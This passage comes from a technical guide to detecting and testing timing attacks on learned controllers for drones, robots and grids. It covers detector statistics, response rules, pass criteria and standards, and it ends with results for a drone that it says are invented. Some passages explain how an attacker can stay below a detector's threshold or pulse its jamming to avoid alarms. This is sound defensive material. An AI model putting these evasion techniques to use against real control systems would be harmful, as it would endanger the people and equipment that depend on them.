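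A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations until they become significant. After each arrival, it updates a number S:

S = max(0, S + interval − 21).

The 21 is the normal interval plus an allowance of 1 ms, so S tends to fall in normal operation. Normal intervals of 19, 22 and 20 ms give S = 0, 1 and 0. If the attack then produces intervals of 23, 21, 24 and 22 ms, S becomes 2, 2, 5 and 6. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold.

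A standard approximation gives the average number of messages before an alarm:

N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²).

Here Δ is the average change in S per message before the floor at zero applies, and b is the threshold plus 1.166, both in standard deviations. Δ is −0.5 in normal operation and +0.5 under this attack.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the attack | Delay added by then |
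|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 19 s | 10 ticks (0.21 s) | 21 ms |
| 20 ms | 47 min | 20 ticks (0.41 s) | 41 ms |
| 30 ms | 117 h | 30 ticks (0.61 s) | 61 ms |

Raising the threshold by 10 ms makes false alarms about 150 times rarer and delays detection by only ten ticks. But in those ten ticks the attacker can add another full tick of delay, which can be enough to make a loop unstable, as in the water-level example. The designer should therefore work out how much delay the controller can tolerate before choosing the threshold.

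An attacker who knows the allowance can stay below it. If the attacker delays each message by 0.5 ms more than the last, the average interval is 20.5 ms and S still tends to fall. With a threshold of 20 ms, the alarm goes off after about 2,070 messages on average, by which time the delay is more than a second. The attacker can add two ticks of delay in 1.6 s with about a 4% chance of setting off the alarm.

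The controller can detect a slow increase in delay by also checking the total delay, which it can count in ticks using the command labels described earlier. It can do so as soon as the count leaves its normal range, unless the attacker can falsify the labels. Timestamps also work, but only if the attacker has not changed the clocks.

Real intervals are rarely independent. On the Wi-Fi networks that Wikman and colleagues recorded, slow messages tended to cluster, which can make false alarms much more frequent than the formula predicts. A tester should run the detector on long recordings from the real network and count the alarms.

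### Lost messages need their own rule

One lost message makes the next interval 40 ms and raises S by 19 ms. If the radio normally loses 2% of messages, this happens about once a second, and the test with a 20 ms threshold would give a false alarm every few seconds. Sequence numbers solve this because the receiver can divide the interval by the number of messages it should have received and count the missing ones separately.

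The simplest rule is to raise an alarm after several consecutive messages are missing. With independent losses of 2%, three consecutive losses occur about every 43 minutes and four about every 35 hours. The rule has to use a timer, because a detector that updates only when a message arrives cannot raise an alarm while the channel is blocked.

In the earlier threat model, the wireless drone's attacker could block ten ticks in every 100 without setting off the packet-loss alarm. A detector that responds to four missing commands in a row catches a ten-tick burst after 0.08 s, with six blocked ticks still to come. An attacker who knows this rule can block three commands, let one through and repeat, so the detector also needs a limit on losses over a longer period. A limit of ten blocked ticks in every 100 still allows three of these shorter bursts, and the tester should check whether they can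 do any harm.

This detector has to run on the drone. The ground computer sends the commands, so it cannot detect that they are not arriving unless the drone sends acknowledgements over a channel that still works.

### Finding the drone that delays messages

Research on drone networks has looked at a slower problem, in which a hostile drone holds a message for too long. Drones out of range of the ground station pass messages to each other, sometimes carrying a message until they meet the next drone, so the delay is hard to distinguish from ordinary waiting.

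Two early detectors used machine learning. *ETD* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines features of the delay, the drones, the messages and their connections. According to *DATAMUt* (Soltani, Corò and colleagues, 2025), ETD trains a one-class model, which learns normal behaviour, and gives each drone a trust value. It then clusters the drones into trusted and suspicious groups. *HOTD* (Zhai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes features from several layers of the network software, learns how they relate to the forwarding delay, and groups the drones by how well they fit that relationship.

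Both methods need a lot of data. In Soltani and colleagues' simulations, HOTD took at least 100 rounds to reach about 80% accuracy, and 480 rounds to exceed 90%. That may be good enough to exclude a drone from later missions, but it is far too slow to protect a control loop.

DATAMUt detects delays using a timetable rather than machine learning. The drones fly known routes, so each drone can calculate when it should meet its neighbours. In one example, drone A meets drone B at 25 s and needs 1 s to transmit a message. B receives it at 31 s instead of 26 s and identifies A as the cause of the delay. By then B has missed its meeting with drone C, which ended at 29 s, so it sends the message through another drone. C receives it at 61 s, more than half a minute late.

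In five random scenarios, the method found every hostile drone in a single round. It added 20 bits to a message at each step, compared with 105 for HOTD. But Soltani and colleagues assumed that every transmission takes exactly the same time. If a weak signal stretched one transmission from 1 s to 1.3 s, the rule would flag an honest drone as hostile. They leave variable transmission times to future work, although these are the main reason delay attacks are hard to detect.

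In power grids, a detector also has to estimate how long the delay is. Lou and colleagues' response to an attack starts with adjusting the controller's gain, and the operator cannot choose the gain from an alarm that does not include the delay. Tests of a learned detector for grid control would therefore need to cover its delay estimates as well as its alarms.

### Comparing sensors

If two sensors measure the same movement, a delay on one makes them disagree. Suppose a robot turns at 60° per second and an attacker delays its camera by 100 ms. The heading from the camera is then 6° behind the heading from the gyroscope. If the two headings normally agree to within 2°, the delay is easy to see.

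When the robot stands still, both sensors give the same heading however old the camera image is. An attacker can therefore introduce the delay while the robot is stationary and wait for it to move. The robot could make small turns to check its sensors, but these would interfere somewhat with its task.

### Comparing motion with a prediction

A model of the machine can reveal a delay even when all sensors are equally late. For the water level, the model predicts x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). If an attacker delays the command by one tick, the level changes by u(k−1) instead, and the prediction is wrong by u(k) − u(k−1). Near the set point, both commands are close to zero and the error is too small to notice. If someone then adds 1 cm of water, the controller orders a correction of −0.8 cm and the model predicts a level 0.2 cm above the set point, but the level stays at 1 cm, which makes the delay obvious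 after one tick. Running the model with several possible delays and choosing the best match also gives an estimate of the delay's length.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated drone running the PX4 autopilot. At each step, a simplified model predicts the drone's next state, and the detector calculates the distance between the predicted and measured states. It averages these distances over a short window to get the stability drift. The alarm threshold is the normal mean plus 2.5 standard deviations, which is 0.031 given the reported mean of 0.016 and standard deviation of 0.006. The detector reads only the drone's standard telemetry, so it needs no change to the autopilot.

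In one test, small irregular delays in the control loop gradually disturbed the flight, and the alarm came on average 5.1 s before visible oscillations. When a sensor error grew slowly instead, the alarm came 6.8 s before visible instability. Twenty normal runs produced no false alarms, but that is too few runs to show that false alarms are rare. Even if 14% of normal flights produced one, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be about 5%.

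The 5.1 s lead also depends on how slowly the attack worked. According to the paper's introduction, the alarm for irregular delays came after roughly 8 s. If that describes the same runs, the drone took about 13 s to start oscillating, roughly ten times the longest average time to crash under the learned jammer. Ganiuly and colleagues do not give the size of the delays or the length of the averaging window, both of which a tester would need to repeat the experiment. A long window makes the alarm steadier but slower, so it could miss a one-second attack entirely.

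#### When the attacker falsifies the motion

An attacker who controls the feedback can send data that fit the prediction. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) analyses such an attacker for linear machines. The attacker first watches the machine to learn how it moves, then takes over the commands and sends the controller invented measurements. The controller has the true model and checks the measurements for small mismatches with it.

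For a machine with one state variable, the average evidence per tick is

C = (error in the attacker's model)² × (average squared value of the false state) / (2 × noise variance),

and the time to a decision is about ln(1/ε)/C ticks, where ε sets the permitted chance of a wrong decision. Suppose the model error is 0.1, the average squared state is 4, the noise variance is 1 and ε is 0.001. Then C = 0.02 and detection takes about 345 ticks, or 7 s at 50 ticks a second. If the attacker watches for longer and halves its error, detection takes four times as long.

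The sequential probability ratio test achieves this speed by adding up evidence for and against an attack until one side is strong enough. The cumulative-sum test works similarly but restarts at zero whenever the evidence favours normal operation. The controller can detect an attack sooner by making larger movements, which increase C but use more energy.

### Checking the learner's value estimates

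Many learned controllers have no model of the machine, but they may have a Q-function. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use it to detect false feedback. Their method, Bellman Deviation Detection, calculates a deviation each time the controller takes action a in state s, receives reward r and observes the next state s′:

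d = Q(s, a) − r − γ·V(s′).

If Q is accurate and the feedback is genuine, d averages zero for every pair of state and action. Suppose Q(s, a) is 6, γ is 0.4, the average reward is 4 and the average next value is 5. Then d averages 6 − 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0. If false feedback lowers the average reward to 3.5 and the average next value to 4, d averages 6 − 3.5 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.9.

The detector averages d separately for each pair, ignores pairs with too few visits, and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds (1 + γ)·ε, where ε is an upper bound on the error in Q. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14. The paper's guarantee of detection without false alarms requires

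Φ > 2·(1 + γ)·ε,

where Φ is the smallest shift in average d that the attacker's imperfect model causes for any pair. Here Φ would have to exceed 0.28. The controller must therefore know the machine better than the attacker does.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that the training time the controller needs to keep this advantage grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends learning. They also prove that no detector can make the required training time grow more slowly. In simulation, a controller learned to stay near the middle of a line of 11 positions. Over 1,000 trials for each combination of controller and attacker learning times, a roughly straight line separated the combinations in which the detector usually succeeded from those in which it usually failed, as the proof predicts.

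However, the proportion can be very large. Their formula contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for the simulation's γ of 0.4 but almost 4 million for a γ of 0.99, a common choice in control tasks. These figures are not training times, because the formula gives only the rate of growth, but they suggest the result may be much less favourable for a fast robot.

The guarantee extends to intermittent attacks. If the attacker is active for a share ν of the time, the condition becomes ν·Φ > 2·(1 + γ)·ε. For the guarantee to cover an attacker who is active 10% of the time, the controller's error in Q must therefore be ten times smaller than for one who is always active. If that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the training time, this takes 100 times as much training.

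All of these guarantees hold only as the number of observations grows without limit, so they don't limit how long the alarm takes. Suppose a pair has had 10,000 normal visits with an average d of zero, and an attack then raises d to 0.56. The overall average reaches the threshold of 0.14 only after another 3,333 visits, which take at least 67 s at 50 ticks a second. A cumulative-sum test on d would avoid this delay, because it does not average new evidence with a long normal history.

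Bellman Deviation Detection is designed to detect false feedback rather than late feedback. A stale observation can still produce a deviation, for example if the controller orders a movement and the state appears not to change. The method's proof assumes that the attacker's data follow a fixed model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Delayed data generally do not follow such a model, so a tester would have to measure how well the method detects delay.

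### Attackers who know the detector

Rani and Franceschetti's attacker keeps the average deviation as small as possible by estimating the machine's behaviour from the frequencies the attacker has observed. This tests the detector against an attacker who tailors its model to that detector, but the attacker does not choose when to act to avoid detection. Ganiuly and colleagues made their attacks gradual to hide them from ordinary monitors, but the attacks did not adapt to stability drift. Soltani and colleagues did not test drones that cooperate to hide a delay or vary its length, and acknowledge that both could make detection harder.

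Such tests can change the result completely. In Pasikhani and colleagues' industrial plant, an attacker with full knowledge of the learned detectors avoided almost all detection. The tester should therefore penalise an attacker in training for setting off the alarm, then compare how much harm it does with the detector on and off, because a detector that never catches the attacker may still have forced it into a weaker attack.

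### The cost of a late response

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how quickly the chance of recovering from a visual attack can fall. They placed a small adversarial pattern in the camera images of a simulated robot arm. The arm's vision-language-action policy produced commands in eight-step chunks, each lasting 0.4 s. They switched to a version of the policy trained to recover from such attacks either one or five chunks after the pattern began to affect the robot's actions. The pattern stayed visible throughout.

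| Set of tasks | Success without a response | Response after one chunk (0.4 s) | Response after five chunks (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting 1.6 s longer to respond cut the success rate by more than half on both sets. Two other versions trained on attacked images gave similar results, so when the response came mattered more than which version was used. Each run had only 26 or 28 episodes.

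Removing the pattern did not undo the damage either. When the original policy received clean images again after five chunks, it completed only 36.2% of the LIBERO-Long tasks, compared with 77.9% at the start of the attack. After five chunks of errors of the same size in a fixed direction, it still completed 87.0%. The attack had moved the robot into positions that made it harder to finish in the remaining time.

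These experiments did not involve delayed data, so the percentages do not apply to timing attacks. They also used fixed response times instead of a detector. To repeat the method with a timing attack, a tester can save the simulator's state at several moments, end the attack or start the backup at each one, and record how often the machine recovers. The results show how soon the detector must raise the alarm.

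### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the machine can safely do without fresh data:

- Slowing down reduces the error that old data cause. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in 100 ms, but only 3 cm at 0.3 m/s. For the water-level loop, the equivalent is a lower gain.
- Holding position suits a robot arm with working joint sensors, whereas hold-last may keep the arm moving. A drone can hold its position only if it has a position measurement that the attacker has not delayed.
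- Switching to a local backup, as in run-time assurance, suits a machine that needs constant control. The switch has to happen while the machine is still in a state from which the backup can recover.
- Stopping is safe for a slow cart on level ground. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision.

Rangi and colleagues assume that the controller shuts the machine down or switches to a safe mode after detection. For a robot, starting with a mild response and escalating if the evidence grows is often better. With the cumulative-sum test, the drone could slow down when S passes 20 ms and switch to its backup at 30 ms. Under the attack in the example, these responses would come after about 0.41 and 0.61 s. In normal operation, false alarms would slow the drone about every 47 minutes but trigger its backup only about every 117 hours. A long run of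 missing commands should trigger the backup directly, because the ground computer can no longer tell the drone to slow down.

The machine also needs a rule for returning to its normal controller. If it switches back as soon as one message arrives on time, a pulsed attack can make it alternate rapidly between two controllers, which may be unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Requiring a few seconds of normal arrivals before switching back limits how often the machine can alternate.

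Even with a good detector, most alarms may be false. If real attacks occur once in 1,000 hours and false alarms once in 117 hours, there are about 8.5 false alarms for every real attack. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore alarms or switch the detector off. A false alarm can also cause an accident, for example if a car brakes hard in front of a lorry or a surgical robot stops in the middle of a cut.

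An attacker can cause alarms on purpose. If four missing commands make the drone land, the attacker can end the flight by blocking communication for 0.08 s, while causing a crash may take a much longer block. The tester should trigger each response at many moments during normal operation, including those when it is likely to do the most harm, and record the harm. If landing at a bad moment is more dangerous than a short burst of lost commands, the drone should slow down or hover first.

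## Deciding whether the controller has passed

Testers have to set the pass rule, including the attack budget, before they see the results. Almost any controller survives a small enough attack and fails under a large enough one, so a tester who chooses the budget afterwards can reach either verdict.

A hypothetical drone carries parts through a warehouse. A learned controller on a ground computer sends it a command by radio 25 times a second, so each tick lasts 0.04 s. When a command is missing, the drone repeats the last one it received (hold-last). After four missing commands in a row, it levels itself.

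### Fixing the rule before the first run

The threat-model form already describes the attacker. The tester adds four entries:

- Failure: the drone strays more than 0.5 m from its path, touches something, lands early or takes more than 90 s to reach its last waypoint. Without the last two events, a drone that landed or hovered at the first disturbance would pass.
- Budgets: the drone has to survive 5 blocked ticks in any 50 (0.2 s in any 2 s). The tester also tries 2 and 10 ticks to see how quickly failures increase.
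- Limits: with 95% confidence, the failure rate must be below 1% under every attack at the 5-tick budget, and below 0.1% without an attack.
- Runs: 1,000 one-minute episodes for each attacker at each budget, and 3,000 without an attack.

The allowed failure rate is higher during attacks than in normal flight because attacks are rare. If attackers target one flight in 1,000, a 1% failure rate under attack adds one failure per 100,000 flights, while the same rate in normal flight would cause about 1,000.

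### Comparing attackers at equal budgets

The tester runs the drone with no attack and then against four kinds of attacker, all under the same cap:

- Random timing starts bursts at random moments.
- Periodic timing blocks one burst in every 50 ticks, starting at a different point in each episode.
- The greedy rule predicts one tick ahead and blocks the command if hold-last would take the drone further from its path.
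- The learned attacker trains five times from different random seeds. Its inputs include the budget and the drone's levelling rule.

Every attacker faces the same starting positions, wind and ordinary packet loss, none of which appeared in the learned attacker's training. The whole test takes 27,000 episodes, or 450 hours of simulated flight. Twenty copies of the simulator running in real time would finish it in less than a day.

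The tester then plots the controller's failure rate against the attack budget, with one curve for each attacker. Testing at a single budget can hide differences between attackers, because they may all fail at 2 ticks and all succeed at 10. The tester also uses the curves to check the attackers. An attacker with 10 ticks can choose to use only 5, so if the controller fails less often as the budget rises, the attacker's training went wrong.

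### Confidence limits for zero failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A controller that completes 100 episodes without failing could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and after 3,000, 0.1%. For the drone's 1% limit, 299 episodes would be enough if the controller never failed, but with a single failure it would not pass. With 1,000 episodes, it can fail up to four times and still pass.

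The limits above are one-sided. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided example in which 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The one-sided limit for the same data is 13.9%, so a report should state which kind it uses.

For points in the middle of the curve, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval. With k failures in n episodes, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

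[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

If a controller fails 4 of 10 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 17% to 69%. With 400 failures in 1,000 episodes, the interval narrows to 37% to 43%. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for this reason. Comparing two controllers takes more episodes; according to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each controller.

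The pass rule can also reject a good controller. If the drone's true failure rate were 0.3% under each of the eight attackers and the eight results were independent, it would pass all eight tests only about 20% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass them all about 97% of the time. A designer who expects a rate near 0.3% should ask before the test starts for more episodes to be run.

Adding episodes until the result looks good makes the 95% figure meaningless. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential procedure that allows testing to stop early with statistical guarantees. It works with graded scores as well as success and failure, and graded scores can greatly reduce the number of real flights needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials using success and failure, but 18 using a continuous score. For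 the drone, the score could be its largest distance from the path. This would help to compare two controllers, but a small average distance would not prove that the crash rate is below 1%.

### Episodes and training runs

The formulas apply only to independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence. The same applies if the drone flies ten routes without a reset. Episodes that reuse the same test conditions are not fully independent either. If 1,000 episodes reuse 20 wind recordings, they test the controller in only 20 kinds of wind.

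Training the attacker adds a separate source of variation. Suppose five training runs each produce an attacker, and none of the attackers finds a weakness. By the same formula with n = 5, up to 45% of training runs might still produce an attacker that finds one. Flying another 10,000 episodes against the same five attackers would not change that figure, but training ten attackers instead of five would lower it to 26% if they all failed too.

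The tester should report each training run separately and apply the limit to each one, because an average would hide the most damaging attacker.

Picking the worst run biases the estimated failure rate upward. If ten attackers each make the controller fail in 1% of episodes on average, and each is tested over 200 episodes, the worst will typically show four or five failures, or 2% to 2.5%. To estimate the worst attacker's true failure rate, the tester has to run it again on new episodes.

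### When jam time per failure misleads

Jam time per failure can rank attackers wrongly because it leaves out jamming in episodes that don't end in a crash. Suppose attacker A crashes the drone in 3 of 100 episodes, after 0.4 s of jamming each time, and jams for 4 s in each of the other 97 without causing a crash. Attacker B crashes it in every episode after 0.8 s. A looks twice as efficient by jam time per failure, but dividing total jamming time by the number of crashes gives about 130 s for A and 0.8 s for B.

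A better controller can look worse on average jam time per failure, because the average leaves out the episodes it survives. Suppose an attacker crashes the old controller after 0.3 s of jamming in half the episodes and after 1.5 s in the other half, for an average of 0.9 s. If the new controller still crashes in the 0.3 s episodes but survives the others, it crashes half as often, but its average drops to 0.3 s.

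Comparing an average with a percentile causes a similar error. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, the learned attacker crashed the classical pendulum controller after an average of 22.7 blocked ticks, while a single block starting at the first tick had to last 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes. The learned attacker needed 34 blocked ticks to reach the same 95%. The curve of failure rate against budget avoids these problems because it counts every episode at every budget.

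### Causes of a false pass

Five mistakes can make a fragile controller pass, and each leaves a trace in the data:

- The attacker is weak or badly trained. It does no more harm than random timing, its training runs disagree widely, or the damage is still rising when training stops. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, by contrast, the best attackers usually appeared within the first 10% of the training budget. The tester can also run the attacker against a copy of the controller with two extra ticks of delay. If it cannot crash even that, its failure to crash the original means little. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe a defence called defensive distillation, which makes a network harder to mislead with small disturbances but still fails against stronger attacks.
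- The delay range comes from training. If training used delays of zero to three ticks and the test does too, the curve stays flat to the last point. Adding four and five ticks shows whether it jumps just beyond the range. The tester should also compare the delays in the test with recordings from the real network.
- The attacker does not know the detector. Alarms then stop nearly every attack, and failures rise sharply when the tester switches the detector off.
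- The simulator has no queues. When a blocked channel reopens, the waiting commands may still arrive, oldest first. After ten blocked ticks, a link that carries 30 messages a second needs 2 s to clear the backlog, because 25 new ones arrive each second. In the faulty simulator, the age of the command in use returns to normal as soon as the channel opens. On the real drone it falls gradually.
- The controller already fails without an attack. If it fails in 12% of normal episodes and 13% of attacked ones, the attack seems to add only one point, and a rule based on the increase would pass it. The row for no attack exposes this, and so does an absolute limit.

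Even a perfect test in simulation measures only the simulated drone's performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to reach valid conclusions about real performance. Twenty real flights cannot establish a failure rate below 1% by themselves, but they can show whether the simulator reproduces delays, queues and path errors accurately.

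### Standards for communication and timing faults

The closest match to this procedure is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (2021), which covers driverless ground vehicles such as warehouse carts. It describes four basic impairments: interruption, partial loss, a limited data rate and added latency. Whoever requests the test defines the impairment, the expected behaviour and the number of repetitions. The vehicle first does the task with normal communications, and the standard recommends checking the impairment while the vehicle is stationary.

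ASTM favours software that delays or drops data on a wired part of the network, because radio interference is hard to repeat. The drone's tester can do the same between the ground computer and its transmitter. The tester can start an impairment at a chosen time or place, which allows a simple strategically timed attack, such as blocking commands at a corner. But ASTM's practice uses known impairments and does not include an attacker that searches for the worst one. It also excludes both links between onboard components and faults in positioning systems such as GPS, so it does not cover slow computation or late onboard sensors.

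The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes IEEE 3388, a standard for testing industrial wireless networks. It models sources of radio trouble, called aggressors. According to NIST, the US standards institute, these include jamming, interference and competing traffic. NIST's *Shaping the Future of Connectivity* (2025) reports follow-up work on performance profiles for particular industries. The standard assesses the network, not the machine that depends on it, so a good result does not show that the controller will survive. A tester can still use the measured losses and delays as inputs to the drone test.

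For road vehicles, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures before approval, but it sets no minimum number of trials. Manufacturers must also report any change that affects a vehicle's cyber security performance, and the approval authority can then ask for another test report. Retraining a driving policy could well be such a change.

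Researchers agree less on how to judge slow computation. Gu and colleagues find no standard threat model or measure of success for latency attacks. They recommend stating whether the baseline is the average or the worst-case running time without an attack, because a tenfold slowdown from a low baseline can add less time than a twofold slowdown from a high one.

### The drone's results

Here are the invented results. Each attacker flew 1,000 episodes per budget.

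| Condition | Failures, 2 ticks | Failures, 5 ticks | Failures, 10 ticks | Upper 95% limit at 5 ticks | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.30% | Yes |
| Periodic timing | 0 | 1 | 38 | 0.47% | Yes |
| Greedy rule | 0 | 3 | 121 | 0.77% | Yes |
| Learned, run 1 | 0 | 2 | 214 | 0.63% | Yes |
| Learned, run 2 | 1 | 4 | 262 | 0.91% | Yes |
| Learned, run 3 | 1 | 19 | 410 | 2.8% | No |
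| Learned, run 4 | 0 | 1 | 188 | 0.47% | Yes |
| Learned, run 5 | 0 | 3 | 240 | 0.77% | Yes |
| No attack | 0 in 3,000 episodes | | | 0.10% (no budget) | Yes |

The controller does not pass. Attacker 3 caused 19 failures at the required budget, and the rule allows four. It caused another 17 on 1,000 new episodes, so the first result is unlikely to be bad luck.

The five learned attackers together caused 29 failures in 5,000 episodes, or 0.58%, which is below the limit. This combined rate is not enough to pass the controller, because the operator cannot ensure that a real attacker will use one of the four weaker policies.

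The recordings show the reason for the difference. Attackers 1, 2, 4 and 5 mostly blocked five commands in a row, and the drone levelled itself after the fourth. Attacker 3 waited until the drone banked into a turn, then blocked three commands, let one through and blocked two more, so the levelling rule never took effect. When the tester switched the rule off, attacker 3 caused 21 failures, about as many as before, while the number caused by attacker 2 rose from 4 to 57.

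A rule that levels the drone when four of any six consecutive commands are missing would respond to attacker 3's pattern before the last blocked command, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the radio loses 2% of messages independently, the old rule causes a false alarm about every 70 hours and the new one about every 7 hours. The designer has to decide whether the warehouse can accept the higher rate.

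The changed drone then needs to go through the whole test again, with newly trained attackers. Repeating the test on an unchanged drone is no substitute, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% under one attacker has about a 3% chance of passing against that attacker in a single attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.
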